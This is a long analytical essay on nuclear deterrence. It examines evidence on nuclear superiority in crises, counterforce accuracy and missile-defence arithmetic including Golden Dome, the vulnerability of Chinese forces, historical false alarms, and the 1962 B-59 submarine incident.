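| 2 to 1 | No advantage |
| 18 to 1 | The weaker state deters the stronger 82 per cent of the time |
| 50 to 1 | The stronger state always fails, apart from one disputed case |

Large leads gave no dependable advantage under any of six ways of coding the outcomes, including one that merged allies. This is a problem for Kroenig's argument because the apparent advantage came from crises between fairly equal arsenals, where leaders may not have known who was ahead. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, adds that warhead counts are a poor measure of the balance and that governments often misjudge it. However, the results for very large leads rest on few crises, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Of America's present nuclear rivals, only North Korea falls in the most lopsided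 group.

### The crises that never happened

Having far more weapons probably does not in itself make a state less able to get its way. In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, Fanlo and Sukin argue that a vastly weaker state will usually give in before a crisis begins, because it risks annihilation. It holds out only if giving in would also threaten its existence. The crises on record therefore pit strong states against unusually desperate opponents.

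Superiority could then have a large effect that a list of crises would not show. In an invented example, a state has 100 disputes with its rivals, first with an arsenal equal to theirs and then with a much larger one.

| | Equal arsenals | Much larger arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals give in before any crisis | 40 | 80 |
| Disputes that become crises | 60 | 20 |
| Crises the state wins | 30 | 10 |
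| Success rate in crises | 50% | 50% |
| Disputes it wins in all | 70 | 90 |

A researcher who studied only the crises would conclude that the larger arsenal made no difference, even though it won the state 20 more disputes. Kroenig tried to correct for this kind of selection, as did Sechser and Fuhrmann, but their corrections can use only what researchers can observe, which excludes how much a leader privately cares about a dispute.

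Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser, one of the main advocates of the nuclear revolution, base their argument on selection in *Compelling with the Bomb* and its published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026). They reason that each government assesses the other's weapons and interests before entering a crisis and again before each escalation, and drops out if it expects to lose. On this account, the two states that remain are evenly matched in combined strength and determination, so the outcome depends on what they learn about each other during the crisis, and the nuclear balance no longer predicts which will yield.

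A large nuclear advantage should help, however, if the nuclear threat comes as a surprise, because the threatened government had no chance to take the other side's arsenal into account and stay out of the crisis. Japan in 1945 is the clearest example. Its leaders did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb until it destroyed Hiroshima. The Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria three days later, so historians still argue over how much the bomb contributed to the surrender.

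Downes and Glaser also looked for actual nuclear threats, which earlier researchers had mostly not done. They counted cases that combined a demand for some change with an open or implied threat to use nuclear weapons, and found only ten since 1945. By their count, only 12 per cent of the compellent threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, and 17 per cent of Kroenig's cases, included a nuclear threat. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, compares the remaining cases to drivers following a traffic officer's directions, who are probably not thinking about the gun in the officer's holster.

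Three of the ten threats succeeded at least in part: the American threats to Japan in 1945 and to the Soviet Union in 1962, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. Downes and Glaser conclude that nuclear compellence occasionally works, but that extra warheads bring no bargaining advantage when both sides have large forces that would survive an attack.

They doubt that many rivals have quietly given in to superior arsenals, because nobody would expect a nuclear threat over a minor matter, and they know of no major concession, which would be hard to miss. Their doubt seems reasonable, and the Soviet Union made no such concession even during the American nuclear monopoly. But small concessions could easily escape notice.

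*Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* (Suh, 2023) examines whether a favourable balance also discourages rivals from starting crises. A larger arsenal did not prevent some famous challenges. The Soviet Union demanded that Western troops leave Berlin in 1958 and again in 1961, when the American lead was enormous. In March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island and killed about thirty men, although Soviet leaders believed they could destroy China's tiny arsenal in a first strike. But famous challenges are a biased sample, because they exclude cases in which a rival decided against starting a crisis.

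### Cuba, 1962

Khrushchev sent the missiles to Cuba in secret, hoping to have them ready before the United States found out. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October. On 22 October President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, announced a naval blockade and raised the alert level of American forces. Two days later part of the nuclear force went to DEFCON 2, the second-highest alert level. According to the historians whom Downes and Glaser follow, Khrushchev had concluded by 25 October that he could not keep the missiles in Cuba without a war.

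Khrushchev first offered to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade the island. The next day he asked it to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey as well. Kennedy gave the promise publicly and agreed to the second demand in secret, and on 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles.

The Cuban missile crisis is the model case for believers in superiority. The United States, which had the larger arsenal, ran serious risks, and the Soviet Union publicly backed down. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote during the crisis that the United States had the strategic advantage and should not be timid. Khrushchev also left West Berlin alone, although Soviet forces there were far stronger than the Western garrison.

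Sceptics doubt that the larger American arsenal decided the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy expected an attack on Cuba to lead to a nuclear war whose damage to the United States would far exceed anything at stake on the island. He also traded away the missiles in Turkey, which he had little reason to do if his larger arsenal had already decided the outcome. In 1982 six of his former advisers, including his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wrote that the crisis had shown how little nuclear superiority mattered.

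News of the American nuclear alert, DEFCON 2, reached Moscow too late to affect Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles. He feared an American invasion, so he asked for less when an attack seemed close and more when it failed to come. The United States had overwhelming conventional strength in the Caribbean. *Threading the Needle* (2025) notes that recent research on nuclear crises has concentrated on nuclear superiority and threats, though policymakers also pay close attention to conventional forces. Still, the effects of conventional and nuclear forces are hard to separate here, because Khrushchev expected a war over Cuba to become nuclear.

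Downes and Glaser classify the Cuban missile crisis as partly a surprise. Khrushchev had counted on secrecy and had not chosen a nuclear confrontation, so the nuclear balance could affect him in a way it would not have affected a leader who expected the crisis. Even so, Downes and Glaser do not regard the outcome as a clear American victory.

The Cuban missile crisis is also a poor guide to crises between states with secure second-strike forces. In 1962 the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles at home that could reach the United States, and many were vulnerable. American commanders could not promise Kennedy that a first strike would keep every missile from getting through, but the United States was closer to being able to disarm the Soviet Union than it is to being able to disarm Russia today. The American lead had also helped cause the crisis. Khrushchev put medium-range missiles in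 Cuba partly because it was a quick way to bring more warheads within range of American cities.

### How much twenty crises can support

The 1969 Sino-Soviet border crisis shows how much deciding who won a crisis depends on judgement. Kroenig records a Soviet victory and the ICB project a stalemate. Downes and Glaser find two Soviet threats with different results. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on models of Chinese nuclear plants, and China still refused to discuss the border. In August, Soviet diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a strike on those plants. The director of the CIA leaked the question, and China soon agreed to talks. It conceded nothing in them, so whether the Soviet Union won depends on whether it wanted talks or territory.

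A few such decisions can change the result. In a simplified record of 15 crises with one winner each, the superior state won 11. If each crisis were decided by a coin toss, it would win at least that many about 6 per cent of the time. Higgins and colleagues would, among other changes, leave out the Congo, recode the 1969 crisis and the 1995 Taiwan Strait crisis as stalemates, and add Korea as a victory for the inferior Soviet Union. With these four changes, the superior state won 8 of the 13 crises that had a winner, and coin tosses would give it at least that many wins 29 per cent of the time.

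Pooling the crises also assumes that they all work the same way. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) questions this, and with reason. The nuclear balance should matter more when one side might gain by striking first than when neither could, so an average across both kinds of crisis may not describe either one accurately.

The evidence is too thin to show that superiority never helps. But superior states failed to achieve their goals in nearly half of Kroenig's own cases, which counts against the idea that superiority gives a state dependable control over its rivals. The evidence also does not support building more warheads to win crises against much weaker nuclear states, because states with large leads have the worst record.

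Debs (2026), in *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security*, built a formal model in which the nuclear balance matters militarily, and found that greater nuclear capabilities clearly improve a state's security only in narrow circumstances. If they make striking first more attractive, they may get the state a better peacetime settlement, but only by raising the risk of disaster.

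## Damage limitation by counterforce and missile defence

Damage limitation means reducing the harm an enemy could do in a nuclear war by destroying its weapons before launch, intercepting them in flight, or both. A larger arsenal may give a state little control over its rivals in peacetime but still be useful in a war, because it could destroy enemy missiles in their silos. The United States has pursued damage limitation in some form since the 1950s, even under presidents who said that nobody could win a nuclear war.

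### Why governments try to escape mutual deterrence

Colin Gray and Keith Payne made the best-known case for damage limitation in *Victory Is Possible*, a 1980 *Foreign Policy* article. They argued that deterrence may fail, and that a government prepared only to retaliate could then do little except kill Soviet civilians after Soviet missiles had killed Americans. Gray and Payne wanted counterforce strikes, missile defences and civil defence that together might hold American deaths to about 20 million, a loss from which they thought the country could recover.

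Their other argument was about extended deterrence, which means protecting an ally by threatening to retaliate on its behalf. The United States had promised to defend West Germany with nuclear weapons if necessary, although the Soviet Union could have destroyed American cities in return. Gray and Payne thought the promise would be more credible if the United States could expect to survive Soviet retaliation.

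Jervis had already answered similar arguments in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979). He argued that a military advantage is of little use unless it protects a country's cities, which no American force could do against the Soviet arsenal. A president deciding whether to fight over Berlin would compare 20 million dead Americans with none, and would take little comfort from avoiding 100 million deaths. Glaser's *Analyzing Strategic Nuclear Policy* (1990) reached much the same conclusion and added that weapons meant to limit damage could make a crisis more dangerous.

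These answers work better against the argument about allies than against the argument that deterrence may fail. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Glaser and Fetter (2016) explain why. They quote McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who called a decision that led to losing even one city to a hydrogen bomb "a catastrophic blunder". A leader who thinks this way will avoid a nuclear war whatever forces the country has. But once an enemy seems about to launch, the leader must either wait and risk a first strike or attack and certainly suffer a weaker second strike, and losing ten cities is much better than losing a hundred.

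Officials have often confused the two situations. Clark Clifford, Johnson's last defence secretary, wrote that the Soviet Union would lose its deterrent if the United States could cut American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. Glaser and Fetter doubt this, because they cannot think of anything a president would do at a risk of 10 to 40 million deaths but not at a risk of 120 million. They agree that the lower toll would be far better if war came anyway.

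### How accuracy changed the odds

A warhead destroys a silo if it explodes close enough. The greatest distance at which it can do so is its lethal radius, r. The median miss distance, m, is the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. The chance that a warhead destroys its target, if its missile works, is

P = 1 − 0.5^((r/m)²).

A warhead with a lethal radius of 200 metres and a median miss distance of 100 metres has a 94 per cent chance of destroying the silo. If only 80 per cent of missiles work, the chance falls to 75 per cent. Aiming two warheads from separate missiles at the silo raises it back to 94 per cent. The table keeps the lethal radius at 200 metres and changes only the accuracy.

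| Median miss distance | Chance if the missile works | With 80% reliability | Two warheads, 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 16% | 13% | 24% |
| 200 m | 50% | 40% | 64% |
| 100 m | 94% | 75% | 94% |
| 50 m | over 99.9% | 80% | 96% |

Improving missile accuracy helps an attacker enormously at first, but further improvements hardly help once missile failures become the main problem. The attacker can overcome much of that problem if it can see which missiles have failed and quickly send replacements.

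Accuracy matters more than explosive power. The lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so halving the miss distance helps about as much as increasing the yield eightfold. Defenders can respond by strengthening the silo. Leitenberg (2026) writes that a moderately accurate missile might seriously threaten a Soviet silo built to withstand 300 pounds of pressure per square inch, but probably not one built for 2,000. In the example above, that much strengthening would shrink the lethal radius to about 106 metres and cut the chance of destruction from 94 to about 54 per cent.

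Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued since 2006 that improved accuracy has made hardened silos vulnerable. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center summary of their 2017 article, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. With an unchanged warhead, that improvement would require the median miss distance to shrink by about four-fifths. If two such warheads were aimed at each of 200 silos, about 166 silos would have survived in 1985 and about two would survive today. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because American planners in 1985 would have used their more accurate land-based missiles against silos.

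In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) modelled a surprise American attack on Russia, whose forces had decayed badly since the Cold War. They found that the United States could plausibly destroy every Russian weapon able to reach it, and they called this ability nuclear primacy. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006) stressed that they meant literally every weapon.

The result depended on striking Russia while its forces were at peacetime readiness. Lieber and Press thought an attack on an alerted Russian force would probably fail. They also had to assume that Russia would not launch its silo missiles on warning, which they considered plausible because its warning system had gaps. These assumptions greatly limit what the model can show about real decisions, because a president would be most tempted to strike during a grave crisis, when Russia would probably have sent more submarines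 to sea and dispersed its mobile missiles.

Lieber and Press also argue that accurate weapons could make counterforce much less deadly. A small warhead delivered accurately can destroy its target by exploding in the air above it, with very little fallout. They do not think conventional bombs can reliably destroy the same targets. Their 2016 paper, *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, compares the largest American conventional bomb, with a force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, with the least powerful American nuclear weapon, at about 300 tons. However, low fallout would not save people near the explosions, and War on the Rocks' *Two Myths about Counterforce* points out that many counterforce targets are in cities.

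In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) extended the argument from silos to weapons that rely on hiding, and concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce and avoid cutting its arsenal. In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) objected that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. If the objection is right, better technology mainly threatens weaker states, which fits Lieber and Press's view that the gap between strong and weak nuclear powers is growing.

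### Finding weapons that move

Austin Long and Brendan Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) gives historical evidence that hiding nuclear forces is less safe than it looks. Long and Green found that the United States spent heavily during the Cold War on intercepting signals from Soviet mobile missile units and had some success in locating them. Lieber and Press add that during some periods American submarines trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. The Soviet Union could have protected these forces better but, as Glaser and Fetter acknowledge, did not always operate them as survival required.

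This history weakens the claim that a secure second strike is easy to keep, but it is much weaker evidence that the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union. Following every submarine for a time does not show that the United States could have sunk them all on a chosen day while also destroying more than a thousand land-based missiles. The Soviet Union later built quieter submarines and kept many of them close to home, where its navy could protect them.

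The 1991 Gulf War is the usual evidence that mobile launchers are hard to destroy. American aircraft flew roughly 1,000 missions over six weeks searching for Iraq's 30 or so mobile launchers, without one confirmed kill, while Iraq fired 88 missiles. Glaser and Fetter think the comparison with China is imperfect. China's DF-31A missile is ten times as heavy as an Iraqi Scud and travels with a convoy of support vehicles. In Iraq, American crews often detected launchers but could not locate them precisely enough for conventional bombs, whereas a nuclear warhead could have destroyed a launcher without hitting it directly.

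Persistent surveillance would help an attacker more than bigger bombs would. Glaser and Fetter estimated that radar satellites able to follow vehicles across China would cost at least $100 billion. Small camera satellites could be far cheaper, at perhaps $100,000 each, but they cannot see at night or through cloud. AI could speed up searching their images. China could respond with decoys, tunnels, jamming and more launchers, and Glaser and Fetter expected it to stay ahead.

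### Could the United States limit the damage from China?

Whether counterforce and missile defence can limit damage depends on what counts as limiting it. In the 1960s the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, defined assured destruction as the ability to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Analysts at the time thought this would take 200 one-megaton warheads, but they counted only blast and not fire. Later studies suggested that 40 such warheads could kill a fifth of Americans. Glaser and Fetter therefore use a range, from ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities to an attack equivalent to 40 megatons on cities. Even the smaller attack would be terrible, since the ten largest American metropolitan areas produce more than a third of the country's output.

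In 2016 China had about 45 missiles that could reach major American cities. About 20 were in silos, and the United States could probably have destroyed almost all of them. The other 25 or so were mobile, and Glaser and Fetter thought they would survive if China dispersed them early in a crisis. If 80 per cent of those worked, China could launch 20. If the United States fired two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor had a 30 per cent chance of hitting, about ten missiles would get through. If China also used decoys and attacked the American radars, nearly all 20 would arrive. The United States could therefore keep the damage below the upper end of the range but not the lower end.

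In a 2015 study cited by Glaser and Fetter, the RAND Corporation found the same trend. It estimated that, at low alert, 6 Chinese warheads would have survived an American strike in 2003, compared with 15 to 27 in 2017. At high alert, the estimates were 15 for 2003 and 41 to 72 for 2017. China's missile submarines added little in 2016 because they were noisy and would have needed almost two weeks to come within range of the mainland United States.

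In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang modelled a Soviet first strike on China in 1984 and American first strikes in 2000 and 2010. In all three cases, he found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured. Nobody attacked, and Wu infers that China's leaders set a very low standard for effective deterrence. They relied on what he calls first-strike uncertainty, meaning that an attacker could not be confident of destroying all of China's nuclear weapons.

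A little uncertainty about whether China could retaliate may not be enough to deter its adversaries. *Certainty of Uncertainty* notes that such uncertainty did not prevent the Soviet nuclear threats of 1969, and that Chinese leaders did not feel confident until the mid-1980s. The fact that nobody attacked China is also weak evidence that this standard was adequate, since neither superpower had a strong reason to attack in most of those years. Wu nevertheless agrees with Glaser and Fetter about the direction in which China's deterrent is changing. In a talk on his model, Wu (2019) called it highly unlikely that the United States could push that deterrent below its 2010 level.

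China's roughly 320 new silos came after these studies. By a rough calculation, if each silo holds a missile with one warhead, and an attacker aims two warheads at each silo with the combined 94 per cent chance of destroying it, about 20 missiles survive. With Lieber and Press's figure of 90 per cent for each warhead, only about three survive. The silos alone therefore do not guarantee retaliation unless China launches before the attack arrives.

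But the attacker has to use 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed, and would then have fewer left to deter Russia. If only 100 silos hold missiles and the attacker cannot tell which, it still has to use all 640. Most of China's other land-based long-range launchers are mobile. They probably now number about a hundred. Glaser and Fetter expected that, against a force of that size, the United States would come close to losing its ability to limit damage even at the upper end of their range. China's main remaining weakness is that it keeps most of its warheads in storage, where a surprise attack in peacetime could catch many of them.

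### Would it be worth the cost?

A capability that reduces the damage from a nuclear war may also make war more likely. Let q be the chance of nuclear war and L the loss it would bring, and let the capability change these to q′ and L′. It reduces the expected loss only if

q′L′ < qL, or equivalently q′ / q < L / L′.

Suppose counterforce cuts the number of warheads that reach American cities from 20 to 10. Those ten would fall on the largest cities, so the loss might shrink by only a quarter. The capability would then be worth having only if it raised the chance of war by less than a third. If it let only one warhead through and cut the loss by nine-tenths, it would be worth having even if it made war several times as likely. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a modest capability may do more harm than good even if a nearly complete one would be worth having.

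Glaser and Fetter expect damage limitation to raise the chance of war. China might use some weapons early for fear of losing them, give local commanders authority to launch, or fire on a false warning. The United States might attack before Chinese missiles disperse. The competition would also worsen peacetime relations through the security dilemma. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned that American capabilities could push China to expand its force or adopt launch on warning, and China has since greatly expanded its force.

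Wu (2022), in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, gives some reason to think Glaser and Fetter overstate the danger. Wu examined use-or-lose pressure, accidental or unauthorized launch, and damage limitation, and judged it extremely unlikely that a conventional war between China and the United States would inadvertently become nuclear. But this judgment assumes that both sides take precautions and show restraint, and that assumption would be less likely to hold if the United States made a serious effort to destroy China's missiles.

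Glaser and Fetter also think the benefits for allies would be small. Japan is an island country with capable forces, and an invasion would almost certainly require China to attack the American troops based there. Conventional forces can therefore provide most of the deterrence, which NATO did not believe was possible in Europe during the Cold War. Taiwan is a harder case because it is close to China and the United States has no treaty obligation to defend it. But China cares intensely about Taiwan, so even if the United States could save some American cities, that might not change which side would accept more risk.

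Lieber and Press worry more about what a losing enemy would do. An American victory in a conventional war could mean prison or death for an enemy leader, who would then have little to lose by using nuclear weapons to force a ceasefire. For decades, NATO planned to do something similar if the Soviet army broke through. Lieber and Press consider it reckless to face such enemies without good counterforce, although they admit that many countries could protect their weapons much better given time and motivation.

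Their argument is strongest for North Korea, which has few warheads and would probably lose a conventional war. It is weaker for China, which could respond by strengthening its nuclear forces, as they concede. In a 2007 exchange with Lieber and Press, *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?*, the political scientist Tom Sauer predicted that neither Russia nor China would make much effort to close the gap, because one warhead certain to survive was enough to deter. He may be right about what deterrence requires, but China's leaders plainly wanted more. Lieber and Press later warned in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023) that planning to strike only enemy forces would make a three-way arms race likely.

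The United States has never officially settled whether it accepts mutual vulnerability with China. Talmadge (2019), in *China and Nuclear Weapons*, observed that it had long resisted acknowledging this vulnerability. Doing so might reassure China but could also worry Japan and South Korea.

### The arithmetic of missile defence

Suppose an enemy launches 100 warheads and the defender fires four interceptors at each. If each interceptor has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, one warhead in 16 gets past all four, so about six reach their targets on average. Firing seven interceptors at each warhead would bring the average below one. These figures are optimistic because interceptors share software, sensors and design flaws. If a common fault has a one in ten chance of disabling the whole system, the average number of warheads that get through with four interceptors fired at each rises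 from about six to about 16.

Decoys increase the number of interceptors a defender needs, because a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path above the atmosphere. If each of the 100 warheads travels with ten decoys that the defender cannot identify, the defender needs 4,400 interceptors instead of 400, at four per object. An attacker can also destroy the radars that guide the interceptors, or set off a nuclear explosion in space that blinds radars and heat sensors over a huge area.

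The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend its homeland, enough to fire four or five at each of about ten warheads. The system is meant for a small attack by North Korea or Iran. A defence of this size could not stop a full attack by China or Russia, but it may still threaten their ability to retaliate after an American first strike. If counterforce cut a retaliation of 100 warheads to ten, firing four interceptors at each would take only 40, and on average fewer than one warhead would get through.

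The cost-exchange ratio is the defender's cost of cancelling an addition to the attacker's force, divided by the attacker's cost of making that addition. If the defender uses four interceptors per warhead, the ratio is below one only if an interceptor costs less than a quarter as much as an extra warhead and its share of the missile carrying it. Cheap decoys raise the ratio.

In 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, set three conditions for a missile defence worth building. It had to be effective, and it had to survive attack, since a vulnerable defence would invite a first strike. It also had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defences must cost less than adding the weapons to overcome them. Otherwise the other side would build more missiles.

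A defence that fails Nitze's cost test may still make sense against a much poorer country. The American economy is hundreds of times as large as North Korea's, so the United States could afford to spend ten dollars for every dollar North Korea spends, but it could not do that for long against China.

### From the ABM Treaty to Golden Dome

McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, of this logic at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967. Kosygin thought it absurd to object to weapons that protected people. By 1972 Soviet leaders had changed their minds, and the ABM Treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The United States closed its only site, in North Dakota, in 1976, after a few months of full operation, while the Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow.

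Supporters of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty hoped that limiting defences would remove a reason to build more missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union still went on adding warheads for more than a decade, many of them accurate enough for counterforce. Without the treaty they might have added even more, since each had already put multiple warheads on its missiles partly to overwhelm the other's defences.

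In March 1983 Reagan called for research that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) explored lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. Glaser argued in *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984) that even a successful defence could be dangerous. If both superpowers had nearly perfect shields, a small breakthrough by either would leave the other exposed, so both would race to find one. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to the laboratory. The United States had spent about $30 billion on the programme by 1993 without deploying any part of a shield.

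After leaving the ABM Treaty in 2002, the United States built its small missile defence system against North Korea and Iran. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger one, now called Golden Dome, that would also defend against Russia and China. He put the price at $175 billion. Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reported that he promised to have it fully operational before his term ends in January 2029.

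*Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), a study by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), estimates that a system meeting Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon projects about $185 billion over the first ten, less than a third as much per year. The two estimates may describe different systems, because the administration had not published a design and CBO had to assume one. CBO also concluded that even its design could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

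Interceptors in orbit are the most expensive part, and the budget office estimates that they would cost more than $700 billion. They would hit missiles during the first few minutes of flight, before decoys separate. But satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. In a 2025 study, the American Physical Society estimated that the United States would need about 16,000 orbiting interceptors to counter ten North Korean solid-fuel missiles launched together. At 1,600 interceptors per missile, the cost-exchange ratio is far worse than in the four-interceptor example. The society also expected many of the problems with intercepting warheads later in flight to remain unsolved for at least 15 years.

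By December 2026 Golden Dome had passed some early tests. In June the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the first milestone test a "full mission success" (Worthy News, *Golden Dome Missile Defense Test Declared ‘Full Mission Success,’ Hegseth Says*, 2026). In August *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* (Mullick, 2026) reported ground tests by two of the companies competing to build orbital interceptors. The Russian state outlet Sputnik wrote that the companies' early tests covered sending sensor data to the interceptors and checking their engines. Such tests are necessary but show little about whether the system could stop an attack.

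Twelve companies have contracts worth up to $3.2 billion for prototypes of orbital interceptors. The Pentagon has dropped SpaceX and several others from parts of the contest for missing the first milestone, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Interfax-Ukraine's *Пентагон виключив SpaceX із проєкту розробки супутників-перехоплювачів системи ПРО "Золотий купол"*. The Space Force is aiming for a first test in orbit in 2028. That would leave at most about a year to meet Trump's deadline, and deploying thousands of interceptors by then is very unlikely.

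### How Russia and China have responded

In May 2025 Russia and China issued a joint statement calling Golden Dome deeply destabilizing. That October, Putin announced successful tests of the nuclear-powered cruise missile and underwater drone he had unveiled in 2018, both of which would avoid defences built to stop ballistic missiles. Russia hardly needs them to get past Golden Dome, because at four interceptors for each deployed Russian warhead, the United States would need about 7,200 interceptors before counting decoys. Russian fears are more reasonable if the shield only has to stop the warheads that survive an American first strike.

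As well as building more missiles, China has worked on decoys, jamming and multiple warheads. Glaser and Fetter cite research suggesting that its progress had made Chinese experts less anxious about American defences. That was before Golden Dome. Reuters has since reported, in *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (The Korea Times, 2026), that a Chinese satellite fired a projectile at a missile in flight in late October, though it could not establish whether the projectile hit. Like the United States, China would need thousands of such satellites for a reliable shield.

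A few of them could be useful much sooner for attacking other satellites. Two people familiar with the test told Reuters that American officials see the Chinese weapon as a threat to American satellites. The interceptors planned for Golden Dome could threaten Chinese satellites in the same way. Nitze had this problem in mind when he required a defence to survive an attack on itself. An attacker would need to destroy only enough satellites to open a gap above its launch sites for a few minutes. If both countries put such weapons in orbit, each would have a reason in a crisis to shoot at the other's first.

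## How mutual deterrence can fail

Governments want missile defences and counterforce partly because they doubt that deterrence will always hold. The threat of retaliation protects a state only if its rival's leaders know what is happening, control their own weapons and want to survive. Deterrence can therefore fail in four ways. A government may respond to an attack that never happened, someone may use a weapon by accident or without authority, leaders may misread each other in a crisis, or a leader may not care about retaliation.

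### False alarms

Geoffrey Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four occasions when officers had to decide within minutes whether an attack had begun.

| Date | Cause | What the warning suggested | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Software simulating an attack reached live American displays | A massive Soviet strike | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off; satellites and radars showed no attack |
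| 3 June 1980 | A faulty computer chip | Two missiles, then none, then 200 | American bomber crews went to their aircraft; satellites and radars again showed nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight reflected from clouds towards a Soviet satellite | Five American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false |
| 25 January 1995 | A Norwegian-American research rocket | One missile, perhaps meant to blind Russian radars | President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase; the rocket flew away from Russia |

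The best-known story about the American alarms may have the wrong date. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, repeats Robert Gates's account of a call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in November 1979. The caller reported 2,200 incoming missiles, and Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. But Forden puts the November alarm shortly before nine in the morning. The June 1980 alarm began at about 2.26 a.m. in Washington, so the call may have come that night.

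Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. He could not launch missiles himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the satellite had shown hundreds of missiles.

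The 1995 incident was probably less dangerous than its reputation suggests. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age, but Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) found that officials in Moscow quickly realized the mistake. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress that the incident had caused "not a full strategic alert" but greater "strategic inquisitiveness", according to the Nuclear Museum.

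A false alarm is more dangerous when people already expect an attack. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and gives one serious false alarm a year. On a day when the chance of attack is one in a million, an alarm has about a one in 2,700 chance of being real. In a crisis, when the chance of attack might be 1 per cent a day, the same alarm is 79 per cent likely to be real. If a second, independent sensor that catches 99 per cent of real attacks shows nothing, the probability falls to about 4 per cent. The American alarms ended this way, when independent sensors showed no attack.

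### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. It keeps a first strike from destroying missiles in their silos, so an enemy has less reason to attack if it expects this response. But a false alarm could start a war, because missiles can't be recalled after launch.

In 1979 William Odom, an officer on Carter's national security staff, objected to a new option of this kind in the American war plan. He thought the warning systems were not good enough and that the missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos" (National Security Archive, 2019). Odom later received a call from the Pentagon's command centre about a missile apparently launched from a submarine off Oregon, but it was a false alarm. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, he recalled wondering how to use the four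 or five minutes he thought were left.

The United States could give up launch on warning without weakening its deterrent much, because its submarines could still retaliate. Giving it up would weaken China's deterrent more, because China's submarines are weaker and its silos are vulnerable to American counterforce strikes.

### Accidental and unauthorised use

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft forced the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, to surface with exhausted batteries. The National Security Archive (2022) published the only known public account by Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard. In 1997 he described low-flying aircraft, blinding searchlights and more than 300 cannon shells fired past the submarine. He said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could have believed he was under attack and ordered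 a dive. Arkhipov never said that Savitsky had called for the nuclear torpedo, and he left out his own part in what happened.

The rest comes from later recollections. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had started and ordered his crew to dive and prepare the torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment blocked the stairway, which gave Arkhipov time to see that the Americans were signalling and to calm the captain. The order never reached the torpedo officer. Other crew members, none of whom had been on the conning tower, also said that Savitsky had called for the torpedo. The evidence supports a serious near miss but not the popular story in which Arkhipov cast the deciding vote against a launch.

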